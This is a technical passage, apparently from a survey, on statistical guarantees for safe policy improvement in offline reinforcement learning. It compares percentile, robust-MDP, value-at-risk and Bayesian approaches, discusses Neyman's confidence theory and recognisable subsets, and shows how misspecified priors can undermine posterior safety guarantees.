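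Optimising the percentile is NP-hard in general. According to Mannor, it remains so even if the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. An exception is the case of known transitions and normally distributed rewards. Let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take action a in state s. The policy's return is then a weighted sum of the rewards, with the weights x, so it is normal too. If the rewards have posterior mean μ and covariance Θ, the problem becomes

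$$\max_{x}\; x^{\top}\mu - z_{\delta}\sqrt{x^{\top}\Theta\, x}$$

where z_δ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and x must be achievable by some policy. The first term is the expected return. The second is a penalty for uncertainty about it, and standard software can solve the problem efficiently.

Mannor's example is a machine that wears out over time. Some repairs cost 130 on average with a variance of 1, while another costs 100 on average with a variance of 800. The second kind is cheaper on average, but there is a 5% probability that its true expected cost exceeds about 147, compared with about 132 for the first kind. The first kind would therefore be better under the percentile criterion if nothing else differed.

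When the transitions are uncertain, Delage and Mannor maximise an approximation to the posterior mean return instead. The survey reports that the resulting policy falls short of the best percentile by an amount of order 1/√(δN), where N is the number of visits to the least visited state-action pair. Logs from a single baseline policy often lack some actions, in which case N is zero and the result gives no assurance.

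### Credible regions from posterior samples

A more practical approach is to use a robust MDP, which maximises the worst-case return over an ambiguity set. If the set contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, this worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return with at least that probability, so it can't exceed the optimal percentile.

Petrik and Russell build a separate set for each pair of state and action. They draw many transition vectors from the posterior and measure each one's distance from the posterior mean as the sum of absolute differences. The set is a ball around that mean, with the smallest radius that includes a fraction 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws. The posterior probability that at least one of the SA balls excludes its true transition vector is then at most δ. In their example with ten observations, a uniform prior and δ = 0.05, a radius of 0.7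 is large enough, compared with 1.11 from Hoeffding's inequality.

Dividing δ by SA means that the algorithm needs many posterior samples. With 50 states and 5 actions, each ball may exclude only 0.02% of the posterior at δ = 0.05, or one draw in 5,000. A sample of 1,000 draws is too small to estimate a tail of that size. Petrik and Russell assume that they can draw enough samples to make the estimation error negligible.

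These regions work with any model that can produce posterior samples. Behzadian and colleagues favour hierarchical models over independent Dirichlets. In a hierarchical model, the parameters of different states share a common distribution, so data from one state also inform the estimates for others. The model can therefore give useful estimates even when the log contains far fewer transitions than there are states, which is when prior knowledge helps most.

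### A region that is too large

Credible regions also have a weakness, which *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with a single uncertain transition. The system moves from the initial state to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the three probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), with means of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 (the paper's rounding), and δ is 0.2.

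Using 100 posterior samples, they obtain a credible ball with a radius of 0.277. The worst distribution in it is (0.50, 0.32, 0.18), which has an expected reward of

$$0.25 \times 0.82 - 1 \times 0.18 = 0.025$$

The percentile criterion is less pessimistic than the credible-region bound. Lobo and colleagues report that it gives a return of 0.17 at the same confidence level, almost seven times the credible-region bound.

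The gap arises because the ball covers uncertainty that doesn't affect the return. The first two states have the same reward, so the return depends only on the probability p₃ of the third state and equals 0.25 − 1.25p₃. But most of the posterior's spread is in how the remaining probability divides between the first two states, and the ball has to be wide enough to contain it. A ball that wide also allows p₃ to reach 0.18, its value in the worst case. The posterior probability that p₃ is that high is only 0.82²⁰, or 1.9%, so the bound holds with about 98% probability, although the user requested 80%.

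The posterior for p₃ is Beta(1, 20), so the exact percentile is available as well:

$$0.25 - 1.25\,\big(1 - 0.2^{1/20}\big) \approx 0.153$$

The published 0.17 is a little too high, but an error of that size could easily arise in an estimate from 100 samples, and it doesn't affect the argument. If the baseline's return were 0.1, the posterior probability that the new policy is worse would be 7.8%, well within the permitted 20%, but the credible-region method would still reject the new policy.

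Behzadian and colleagues had used the same posterior to argue for changing the region's shape. They measure a region's *span*, the largest difference in expected value between any two distributions in it, and prove that a policy's shortfall from the optimal percentile is at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ. Their algorithm first solves the MDP with the mean transition probabilities to find which next states are valuable. It then narrows the region in the direction that affects the value, widens it in the others, and adjusts its size until it contains enough of the posterior. In the example, this raises the guaranteed return from −0.06 to 0.16. The 0.16 must include some sampling or rounding error, since a valid bound of this kind cannot exceed the exact percentile of 0.153.

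### The value-at-risk update

Lobo and colleagues drop the explicit region altogether. Value-at-risk, a term from finance, here means the highest value that an uncertain quantity reaches with probability at least 1 − α. Their algorithm starts from a provisional value v for each state and repeatedly applies

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\, \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big)\Big]$$

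where p̃ is a random draw from the posterior. For each action, the algorithm calculates the expression in brackets for every posterior sample, sorts the results and takes the one at the α-quantile. It chooses the action with the highest quantile and repeats the process until the values settle.

Setting α to δ/S gives the posterior guarantee. In each state, the true value of the bracket for the chosen action falls below its quantile with posterior probability at most δ/S, so the posterior probability that this happens in at least one of the S states is at most δ. If it happens in none of them, the calculated value is a lower bound on the policy's true value in every state.

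This calculation only has to be valid for the value function the algorithm arrives at, whereas a credible region covers all value functions at once. Petrik and Russell had already exploited this difference in an algorithm called RSVF. Unlike the value-at-risk update, RSVF needs a list of value functions and sets that are adequate for those on the list. It builds the sets, solves the robust MDP, and adds the new solution to the list if the sets don't yet cover it.

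The saving grows with the number of states. For large datasets, where the posterior is approximately normal, Lobo and colleagues prove that any credible region extends further than the set implied by value-at-risk in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}\;\big/\;\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

The numerator is the radius that contains a fraction 1 − α of a normal distribution in S − 1 dimensions, and the denominator is the corresponding distance in a single direction. At α = 0.05, the factor is about 1.9 for 5 states and 5.0 for 50 states.

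The update still gives only a lower bound on the percentile criterion. It uses the bad case for every state, and with 50 states and δ = 0.05, each bad case is at the 0.1% quantile. The loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

In experiments at δ = 0.05, the update achieved a 5th-percentile return of 458 in an inventory problem, compared with 370 for an ordinary credible ball and 454 for a reshaped one. In a pest-control model, where returns are negative, the corresponding figures were −4,577, −6,013 and −5,408. A method that blends average and worst-case performance scored slightly higher in the inventory problem, at 461. Lobo and colleagues drew the test environments from the same posterior as the training environments, so the results measure how well each method optimises the criterion, but not whether the posterior describes the real environment.

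### Harm to subgroups

Jin and Egami use repeated-sampling reasoning to limit harm to individuals. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, use a posterior to limit harm to subgroups. They take the risk that the new policy produces worse outcomes than the existing one for each subgroup with given characteristics, then average it over the subgroups. Their method finds the policy with the highest posterior expected value among those that keep the posterior expectation of this average below a set limit.

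Jia and colleagues apply it to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in the Vietnam War to rate the security of 1,954 regions from 1 to 5. Air force commanders consulted the ratings when choosing targets, and an earlier study found the air strikes largely counterproductive. The researchers use outcomes from January 1970 to look for better versions of the system's decision tables. Their revised tables rate most regions as more secure and give more weight to economic and social factors than to military ones.

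The system's ratings followed fixed rules, so the data contain no two regions with identical inputs and different ratings. Importance weighting can't work because the old policy gave every alternative rating a probability of zero. A Bayesian model can still estimate what would have happened under another rating by extrapolating from similar regions. This is an advantage, but the posterior risk then depends on the prior's assumptions about how outcomes change from one region to the next, which can't be checked against the data.

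In simulations, the limit on posterior risk also kept the true risk low. When the data were noisy, the policy learned under the limit sometimes had a higher average value than one learned without it, because the limit discouraged changes based on chance patterns. But the limit applies to an average, so a small subgroup can be almost certain to lose while the average stays within the limit.

### Gaussian processes and a joint probability

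Some methods that model an unknown function with a Gaussian process provide guarantees that neither fix the environment nor condition on the final dataset. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. After noisy measurements at some inputs, the posterior for the function's value at every other input z is normal, with mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z).

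Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues rely on a guarantee of this sort in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their method, PLS, first uses a fixed log to train a policy that takes a target reward and a target safety cost as inputs. The policy often misses these targets, and its actual cost may exceed the limit b. PLS therefore tries different pairs of targets in the real environment, starting from a pair known to be safe, and uses two Gaussian processes to model the actual reward and cost as functions of the targets. It tries a new pair only if an upper bound on the cost, with an allowance for the distance from pairs already judged safe, stays below b.

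The upper bound lies α_j posterior standard deviations above the mean at step j, where

$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{2\,\ln\frac{|Z|\, j^2 \pi^2}{6\Delta}}$$

Here |Z| is the number of target pairs, Δ is the allowed failure probability and π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. A normal variable lies more than α standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−α²/2). At step j, setting α = α_j makes this bound 6Δ/(|Z|j²π²). Summing over all |Z| pairs gives 6Δ/(j²π²), and summing that over all steps gives Δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With 100 pairs and Δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.0 standard deviations at the first step and 5.3 at the twentieth.

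Each step of this argument uses a posterior probability given the measurements so far. The final statement, that with probability at least 1 − Δ PLS never exceeds the cost limit, averages over both sources of randomness in the model, the draw of the unknown function from the prior and the measurement noise. It resembles the averaging identity above more than either of the two basic guarantees. For a particular function, the failure rate over repeated draws of the noise can exceed Δ, as long as the prior makes such functions rare.

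Wachi and colleagues also give a reason to expect a Gaussian process. They prove that, for a large log of n runs and under several assumptions, the gap between target and actual returns is approximately a draw from a Gaussian process that shrinks as 1/√n, plus a small bias. The gap is random because a different log would have produced a different trained policy. The prior therefore partly describes variation over repeated datasets, which someone who distrusts priors might accept. But PLS uses standard kernels instead of the covariance in the theorem, and it does not model the correlation between reward and cost. The safety guarantee therefore depends on a modelling choice, and Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur when the model is inaccurate.

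In nine simulated robot tasks with five runs each, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost stayed within the limit every time. Safety here means staying below a fixed cost rather than improving on a baseline, and PLS gathers new data, whereas safe policy improvement has only the logged data. Five runs per task are far too few to check a failure probability of a few per cent.

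## What each promise says once the dataset has been seen

Suppose the candidate succeeded in 15 of the trial's 20 episodes. It passes the exact test at δ = 0.05, so the owner deploys it. Its success rate θ is either below the baseline's 0.5 or it isn't, and the trial can't change that. The test accepts a candidate worse than the baseline in at most 2.1% of trials. Can the owner conclude anything about this particular candidate from that figure?

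After seeing the dataset, an owner with a prior can compute a posterior probability that the candidate policy is safe. The confidence level in a coverage guarantee describes how often the test would err over repeated datasets, not how likely this candidate is to be safe.

### Neyman's account

Neyman (1937) set out the theory of confidence intervals in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* and addressed this question there. In his theory, a probability is the size of the set of cases that have some property, relative to the size of the set of all cases under consideration. If there is only one case, the probability has to be 0 or 1. Neyman didn't know the thousandth decimal of π, but it has only one value, so the probability that it is a 7 is either 0 or 1. If someone draws a digit at random from the expansion of π, there are many cases, and the probability can be between 0 and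 1.

An unknown parameter, like the thousandth decimal, is a fixed number. The limits of a confidence interval are random before the data come in, and an analyst can construct them to enclose the parameter with probability 0.99, whatever its value. Suppose the data then produce limits of 1 and 2. Neyman asks whether the probability that the parameter lies between 1 and 2 is still 0.99, and says the answer is "obviously in the negative".

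Neyman defends the method by its accuracy over many uses. An analyst who always collects the data, calculates the limits and states that the parameter lies between them will be right in about 99% of cases in the long run. Neyman says the same holds across a thousand different problems, each with its own parameter and its own distribution of data.

Safe policy improvement ends with deploying a policy rather than making a statement. The company with many hospitals can therefore limit its share of bad updates without knowing the probability that any particular update is bad.

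Neyman went further in a later article (1941), which Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) quote in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. He wrote that when we use a confidence interval, we "decide to behave as if we actually knew" that the parameter is inside it. On his account, this is a decision about how to act and involves no belief about the parameter's value.

Neyman also compares the analyst to the bank in a game of chance. A gambler can choose any bet, just as the parameter can have any value, but the bank's chance of winning is the same for every bet. Once the roulette ball has stopped at 1, the result doesn't help the bank's owner guess how the gambler bet, unless the owner already knows something about the gamblers, which is the kind of knowledge a prior contains. For example, an owner who had noticed that most of them bet on 1 could infer that the bank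 probably lost this spin.

Neyman would not have disputed this. He called Bayes' rule a theoretically perfect solution for parameters that vary at random with a known distribution, but he thought such cases were rare. He also accepted as legitimate Harold Jeffreys's rival theory, in which earlier knowledge can give a claim about a constant any probability between 0 and 1, and he compared the choice between the two theories to that between Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry. His "no" therefore follows from his definition of probability, and an owner who adopts another definition can still ask the question.

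### Two draws from a uniform distribution

Another objection, which doesn't need another definition, is that sometimes anyone can see from the data that the stated error rate is wrong for the case in hand. The standard example goes back to Welch (1939), *On Confidence Limits and Sufficiency, with Particular Reference to Parameters of Location*.

In a simple version, an analyst makes two independent draws from a uniform distribution of width 1 centred on an unknown θ. Each draw is equally likely to fall on either side of θ, so the two fall on opposite sides half the time, and the interval between them is a 50% confidence interval. But no draw can be more than 0.5 from θ, so two draws on the same side can't be more than 0.5 apart. If the draws are 3.1 and 3.8, they are 0.7 apart, so the interval certainly contains θ, and it would be odd to report 50% confidence in it.

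The error rate can be worked out for any distance d between the draws. Given d, their midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within (1 − d)/2 of θ, and the interval contains θ if the midpoint is within d/2 of it. Hence

$$P(\text{interval contains } \theta \mid d) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{d}{1-d} & \text{if } d < 0.5 \\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

When the draws are 0.05 apart, the interval contains θ 5% of the time, and when they are 0.2 apart, it contains θ 25% of the time. In a quarter of all datasets the draws are at least 0.5 apart, and the interval always contains θ. In the other three quarters it contains θ a third of the time, so the overall rate is 50%.

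Statisticians call a group of datasets like this a recognisable or relevant subset. The analyst can tell from the data that the dataset belongs to it, and the error rate inside it differs from the overall rate. The formula above is a frequency over repeated datasets. It holds for every θ and uses no prior, so someone who only accepts frequencies can't dismiss it as a matter of belief.

A safety test can have the same defect. Let θ be a candidate's return minus the baseline's, and suppose the owner deploys the candidate if both draws are above zero. A candidate just below the baseline passes in a quarter of datasets, so the test has a coverage guarantee at δ = 0.25. But that candidate passes in 44% of datasets whose draws are 0.1 apart, and in essentially none whose draws are more than 0.5 apart.

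Morey and colleagues turn the example into a story about a lost submersible. The submersible is 10 metres long with a rescue hatch in the middle, and two bubbles rise from random points along its length. The rescuers can drop only one line, and four statisticians each offer a different 50% confidence interval for the position of the hatch. When the bubbles are half a metre apart, the interval between them contains the hatch in about 5% of cases. An interval of fixed width around their midpoint contains it in 31%, and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior contains it in exactly 50%.

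In confidence theory, an interval is better if it excludes false values more often. By this criterion, the Bayesian interval is worse than the fixed-width one, and the best of the four is the interval between the bubbles, with impossible positions removed when the bubbles are far apart. Welch used this comparison to argue against the Bayesian interval, while Morey and colleagues use it to argue against the criterion.

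The problem is unusually easy to see with the uniform distribution, but Morey and colleagues note that the ordinary Student's t interval also has recognisable subsets, since wider intervals are more likely to contain the true value. Recognisable subsets can also arise with importance weights. Suppose every episode has one decision, and the old policy takes a certain action with probability 0.1 while the new policy always takes it. Each episode that uses the action has a weight of 10, and every other episode has a weight of 0. A log of 20 episodes should contain about two uses, for an average weight of 1. If it contains five, the average weight is 2.5, and the estimated return will on average be 2.5 times the true value.

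Anyone can count the five uses in the log. One remedy is to divide by the total weight instead of the number of episodes. Thomas and colleagues use this version, which has less variance but some bias, to predict which policies will perform best, but their safety test uses the ordinary weights. The difference may hardly matter there because their concentration bound is so conservative, but it matters more for a test whose overall error rate is already close to δ.

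### Replies to the objection

One reply is to follow Neyman and never attach a probability to a particular interval. Morey and colleagues agree that this is consistent, but they reject the common practice of reading the 95% as the probability that the interval computed from the data contains the parameter. They call this the "fundamental confidence fallacy".

They show that this reading contradicts itself. The four intervals for the submersible have the same centre, so each one lies inside the next. If each contained the hatch with probability 50%, the hatch would have zero probability of being inside a wider interval but outside a narrower one, although the data do not rule out those positions.

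The Replication Index blog post *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018) dismisses the critique by asking for the prior odds that a group of psychologists would discover a fundamental flaw after 80 years. This isn't a good argument, because the critique doesn't depend on a new discovery. Morey and colleagues take the correct interpretation from Neyman and the example from the older statistical literature. They criticize how later textbooks and researchers use the intervals.

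Kiefer (1976), in *Admissibility of Conditional Confidence Procedures*, lets the stated confidence vary with how clear-cut the data are, while keeping a frequency interpretation for each stated value. Brown (1978), in *A Contribution to Kiefer's Theory of Conditional Confidence Procedures*, studies procedures that combine a decision with a guaranteed conditional probability that it is correct.

In the uniform example, the analyst would report 25% confidence when the draws are 0.2 apart and 100% when they are 0.7 apart. A quarter of the intervals reported with 25% confidence contain θ. The analyst has to decide in advance which feature of the data the confidence will depend on, but doesn't need a prior.

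This works well when there is an obvious feature. The distance between two uniform draws, for example, measures how informative the data are without favouring any value of θ. The 20-episode trial has no such feature, because all the information about θ is in k, and however the counts are grouped, the frequencies of the groups depend on θ. If the owner conditions on k itself, the error rate for a given θ is 0 or 1 again. Kiefer's approach therefore doesn't give the owner a natural way to say more about a candidate with 15 successes.

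The natural feature of an MDP's log is the number of visits to each state-action pair. The Hoeffding balls that Petrik and Russell describe are already wider for pairs with fewer visits. If an experimenter fixes the visit counts in advance, the error rate is at most δ for each choice of counts. A log of complete runs is more complicated, because the counts depend partly on the transitions the analyst is trying to estimate.

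Others accept the objection but doubt that it matters much in practice. The statistician Bickel argues that using the stated confidence to approximate the result of a conditional analysis is a sensible use of limited resources, but allows that some situations call for more care. In a commentary on Morey and colleagues, Perezgonzalez (2017) suggests that the choice between the two kinds of interval may make no practical difference if the priors are uninformative.

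The trial gives this some support. With 15 successes, the posterior failure probability under a uniform prior is 1.3%, while a candidate with θ = 0.5 gets at least 15 successes in 2.1% of trials. An owner who confused these two numbers would probably make the same decision. The uniform example gives less support, because under a flat prior the formula above is also the posterior probability that the interval between the draws contains the parameter. For a "50%" interval, that probability can be anything from 0 to 100%.

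### Fifteen successes with a different prior

If the prior is informative, the two numbers can be far apart. When Neyman first presented confidence intervals in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley objected that the user learns only that either the parameter is within the limits or something improbable has happened. To choose between these, he argued, one has to judge how likely the different parameter values were beforehand. Morey and colleagues quote this objection, which also applies to the trial. After 15 successes, either the candidate is at least as good as the baseline or the trial produced a result that a worse candidate achieves at most 2.1% of the time.

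Now suppose that good candidates are rare. Of the candidates that reach a trial, 95% have θ = 0.49, slightly below the baseline, and 5% have θ = 0.7. A candidate of the first kind scores exactly 15 successes with probability 0.0121, and one of the second kind does so with probability 0.1789. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta = 0.49 \mid k = 15) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0121}{0.95 \times 0.0121 + 0.05 \times 0.1789} \approx 0.56$$

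The candidate passes a test with an error rate of at most 2.1%, but it is more likely than not to be worse than the baseline. Among 1,000 candidates from this population, 950 are worse than the baseline. About 16 of these reach 15 successes and get deployed, and so do about 21 of the 50 good ones. The owner's 16 mistakes in 1,000 trials are well within the coverage guarantee, but they make up 43% of the 37 deployments. The share is higher among candidates that only just passed.

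| Successes k | Posterior probability that θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|
| 14 | 76% |
| 15 | 56% |
| 16 | 35% |
| 17 | 18% |
| 18 | 8% |
| 19 | 4% |

A posterior guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires 19 successes with this prior, compared with 14 with the uniform prior.

The 56% depends on the prior. It is a reasonable estimate of a real frequency if the owner has followed hundreds of earlier candidates and 95% of them turned out to be slightly worse than the baseline, but it is no more reliable than a guess if the owner made up the 95%. If half the candidates were of the worse kind, the posterior failure probability after 15 successes would be 6%, and if 44% were, it would be 5%. A defender of coverage can fairly point out that the 2.1% doesn't depend on the prior.

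The example also shows a weakness of both guarantees, which is that they consider whether the new policy is worse but not by how much. A candidate with θ = 0.49 loses one success in a hundred episodes, while one with θ = 0.7 gains twenty. Under the two-point prior, the expected success rate after deployment is 0.56 × 0.49 + 0.44 × 0.7, or about 0.58. An owner who cares about average results should therefore deploy the candidate, even though it probably counts as a failure. An allowance ζ of 0.01 would remove the problem here, because neither kind of candidate would then count as a failure.

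### Which claim each proof supports

Authors in this field don't always state the claim their proof supports. Thomas and colleagues call the safety of a single policy "a statement about our belief", but their proof only limits how often the algorithm's test would pass a bad candidate.

This limit is slightly stronger than their definition of a safe algorithm requires. Because the candidate comes from separate training data, the limit holds for each possible training set, not just on average over them. In Kiefer's terms, the guarantee is conditional on the training data.

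The policy has passed a test that a bad candidate passes with probability at most δ. That probability isn't conditional on the test data, so it can't give a degree of belief in the policy.

Laroche and colleagues want the policy with the highest posterior mean return among those that satisfy their posterior constraint. Both the constraint and the objective require a prior, but SPIBB doesn't take one as an input.

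They drop the posterior when they introduce Ξ, a set of environments that is supposed to contain the true one "with high probability". To meet the original criterion in this way, Ξ would have to contain at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability given the dataset in hand. They instead use Hoeffding's inequality to set its radius, so their safety theorem is a coverage guarantee. They also replace the posterior mean in the objective with the return in the environment estimated from the observed frequencies.

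The two requirements on Ξ can differ considerably. After 16 successes in the trial, Hoeffding's lower bound on θ is 0.526, so the values from 0.526 to 1 form a 95% confidence set. Under the two-point prior, this set has a posterior probability of only 65%.

With a flat prior, the Hoeffding ball can be wide enough to support a posterior claim too. In Petrik and Russell's example with ten observations, the credible ball has a radius of 0.7 and the Hoeffding ball a radius of 1.11. Their centres are less than 0.1 apart, so the credible ball lies inside the Hoeffding ball. An analyst who accepts the flat prior can therefore assign the Hoeffding ball at least as much posterior probability as the credible ball, at least for that one transition. But the analyst has to check this for each prior and dataset, and the SPIBB theorem doesn't establish it.

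Engelen and colleagues state their safety guarantee as a probability without saying what is random, but it is clear from their argument that it is the dataset. They adapt SPIBB to environments where the user knows that several transitions share the same unknown probability, such as the chance of slipping on an icy grid. If the log contains 30 visits to one icy square and 50 to another, the algorithm pools them into 80 observations of the same slip probability. They argue that SPIBB's proof still applies because pooling only merges two identical experiments into one. The result is again a limit on the fraction of bad datasets, and it applies to every environment where those transitions share a probability. If the two squares are not equally slippery, the guarantee no longer holds.

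Engelen and colleagues also note that experimenters often choose δ and the threshold for how many visits are enough, then calculate the allowance ζ. The tightest formula they cite for ζ includes the difference between the two policies' returns in the estimated environment, so ζ depends on the log, like a confidence limit. Before the log is collected, the probability that the inequality will hold is at least 1 − δ. Once the log has produced a particular value of ζ, the inequality either holds or doesn't, as in Neyman's example with the limits 1 and 2.

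An organisation can separately calculate the posterior probability that a policy from any of these algorithms is worse than the baseline. It chooses a prior, draws environments from the posterior, and compares the two policies' returns in each one. If the new policy is worse in 560 of 10,000 draws, P(F | D) is about 5.6%. The calculation depends on the prior but not on how the algorithm found the policy.

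## How a wrong prior undermines the posterior guarantee

Suppose the trial's owner believes strongly in the candidate and uses a Beta(30, 10) prior, perhaps because the same team's previous candidates did well. This prior has a mean of 0.75 and counts for about as much as 40 earlier episodes, 30 of them successful, so it has twice the weight of the trial's data.

After k successes in 20 episodes, the posterior is Beta(30 + k, 30 − k). At k = 7, the posterior probability that the candidate is worse than the baseline is 3.4%. This is below δ = 0.05, so the owner deploys the candidate even though it failed in 13 of 20 episodes. At k = 6, the probability is 5.9%, slightly above δ. Under a uniform prior, the probability after seven successes would be 91%.

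| True success rate θ | Datasets that lead to deployment, Beta(30, 10) prior (k ≥ 7) | Datasets that lead to deployment, uniform prior (k ≥ 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 75.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.45 | 87.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 94.2% | 5.8% |

If θ is 0.45, the rule deploys the worse policy in 87% of datasets. A candidate with this θ typically has nine successes, and the owner would then report a risk of 0.9%.

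The owner's arithmetic is correct. The prior gives success rates below 0.5 a probability of only 0.05%, or about 1 in 1,900. An owner who believed this could have skipped the trial, because the posterior guarantee already holds before the first episode. If the belief rests on thousands of earlier candidates, of which about 1 in 1,900 was worse than its baseline, the 87% hardly matters, because it applies only to a kind of candidate that almost never turns up. But if success rates are actually spread evenly from 0 to 1, the owner deploys two thirds of all candidates, and a quarter of those are worse than the baseline.

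More episodes at the same 45% success rate would correct for this prior. With 27 successes in 60 episodes, the posterior failure probability is 8% and the owner keeps the baseline. With 90 successes in 200, the failure probability reaches 50%.

### How far the damage can go

The posterior guarantee does put some limit on failures in a particular bad environment. Let M be an environment in which deploying the candidate is a failure, and let p(M) be its prior probability. If the prior is right, the overall failure probability P(F) is at most δ, by the averaging identity for posterior guarantees. Failures in M are part of that total:

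$$p(M)\,P(F \mid M) \;\le\; P(F) \;\le\; \delta \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(F \mid M) \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{p(M)}$$

This second inequality doesn't depend on how often M actually occurs, so it holds even when the prior is wrong. With p(M) = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the rule deploys on at most 25% of datasets from M. With p(M) = 0.01, the bound is 500%, so it doesn't limit how often the rule deploys.

The protection follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. At δ = 0.05, the owner deploys only if the posterior odds on M are at most 1 to 19. If the prior odds were 1 to 4, the data must favour the other environments by a factor of at least 4.75, which happens with probability at most 4/19, or 21%, when M is the true environment. If the prior odds were 1 to 99, the owner can deploy with no evidence against M, and even when the data mildly favour it.

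With a continuous prior like the owner's, each single θ has probability zero, but the same bound applies to the average failure rate over a group of environments. For the group θ < 0.5, the Beta(30, 10) prior gives a bound of 0.05/0.00053, or about 94. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no protection.

Usually an organisation is less interested in one environment than in the whole collection where it will use the method. Suppose the real environments follow a distribution q, and q is nowhere more than C times as dense as the prior p. Then

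$$P_q(F) = \int P(F \mid M)\,q(M)\,dM \;\le\; C\int P(F \mid M)\,p(M)\,dM \;\le\; C\delta$$

If the prior puts the share of bad candidates at 10% when it is actually 30%, and is otherwise accurate, then C is 3 and the probability of deploying a bad policy is at most 15% instead of 5%. This bound is reassuring when the prior's errors are small, but useless when the prior assigns almost no probability to something that happens regularly, because C is then very large.

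Another bound is more useful in that case. Let ε be the total-variation distance between p and q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of environments. The failure probability can't change by more than ε, so it is at most δ + ε. If the prior gives zero probability to a group of environments that make up 10% of the real ones, C is infinite, but δ + ε is only 15%.

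*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) gives a related result for Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws an environment from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. Over H rounds, a wrong prior changes the expected reward by at most order H²ε, up to logarithmic factors, where ε measures how wrong the prior is. This result concerns expected reward rather than the probability of failure, but here too the bound grows gradually with the error in the prior.

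Both Cδ and δ + ε limit failures as a share of all uses. The more attractive part of the Bayesian guarantee limits the share of *deployed* policies that are bad, and a wrong prior can loosen that limit by a larger factor. If good candidates are much rarer than the prior implies, the owner also deploys less often, so mistakes make up a larger share of the deployed policies.

### Errors that the log leaves in place

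In the trial, every episode gives the owner information about θ, so the data eventually outweigh a bad prior, but even a very large dataset from an MDP can leave parts of the prior unchanged.

The extreme case is a transition with prior probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no data can raise that probability above zero. Behzadian and colleagues let users declare some transitions impossible, and they explain in Remark 4.4 that every distribution in the ambiguity set then gives those transitions probability zero. They rightly present this as a useful feature. In a model with 100 patient states, most changes within a single week can't happen, and ruling them out makes the ambiguity set much smaller.

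If the log contains a transition that the prior rules out, the analyst will notice, because every environment the prior allows gives the log zero probability and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. A ruled-out transition that hasn't occurred yet is more dangerous. Suppose the prior rules out organ failure, but a dose causes it in 1% of weeks. If the log records 50 such weeks, 61% of logs will contain no case of it. The posterior probability of organ failure is then zero, and a smaller δ doesn't help, because the larger set of environments still includes none in which organ failure can occur.

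Methods without a prior can make a similar mistake. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell shrink the Hoeffding sets by treating every transition missing from the data as impossible. A transition with a true probability of 0.05 is missing from 36% of samples of size 20, and the modified set then excludes the true transition probabilities. The proof of the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these modified sets.

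Untried actions are a more common problem. If each state-action pair has its own independent prior, data about one pair don't change the posterior for any other pair. A hospital may have a million records of its usual dose, but its posterior for a dose it has never given is still exactly the prior. The prior alone can then determine whether a policy that relies on the new dose satisfies the posterior guarantee.

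The failure rate over repeated datasets can reach 100%. Suppose the true environment is M, where the new dose is harmful, but the prior gives M a probability of 1% and the log never includes the dose. If nothing else in the log bears on M, its probability stays at 1% for every dataset, so the rule accepts the dose every time. Coverage methods are conservative about the missing data. With no observations of the dose, the Hoeffding ball includes every possible distribution, and SPIBB copies the baseline.

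An algorithm that can gather its own data could in principle test the action, but a wrong prior may stop it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes a choice between safe options that succeed half the time and risky ones that succeed either a quarter or three quarters of the time. The wrong prior gives the better rate a probability of only 1/T² for each risky option, where T is the number of rounds. Thompson sampling tries a risky option only if it draws the better rate for that option. With ten risky options and 1,000 rounds, the probability that it ever tries one is at most 1%. It therefore keeps choosing the safe options and loses about a quarter of a success per round when a good risky option exists, however long it runs.

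This prior is too pessimistic, which reduces reward. In safe policy improvement, a prior that is too optimistic about an untried action reduces safety instead, and the algorithm has no later rounds of data that could reveal the mistake.

Choosing a flat prior doesn't avoid the problem. Take an untried action with 100 possible next states, one of them catastrophic, and give the transition probabilities a Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to 1. This prior treats all lists of 100 probabilities as equally likely, which sounds neutral. The probability of the catastrophic state then has a Beta(1, 99) distribution, and

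$$P(p_{\text{cat}} < 0.05) = 1 - 0.95^{99} \approx 0.994$$

Without any data, the prior is 99.4% sure that the action leads to the catastrophe less than 5% of the time. This confidence comes from the number of states in the model:

| Possible next states | Prior probability that the catastrophe's probability is below 5% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 18.5% |
| 10 | 37.0% |
| 20 | 62.3% |
| 50 | 91.9% |
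| 100 | 99.4% |

Describing the harmless outcomes in more detail therefore makes the action look safer, even though nobody has learned anything about the catastrophe. If the new policy beats the baseline whenever the catastrophe's probability is below 5%, a posterior guarantee at δ = 0.05 allows deployment with no data in the 100-state model but not in the 50-state one.

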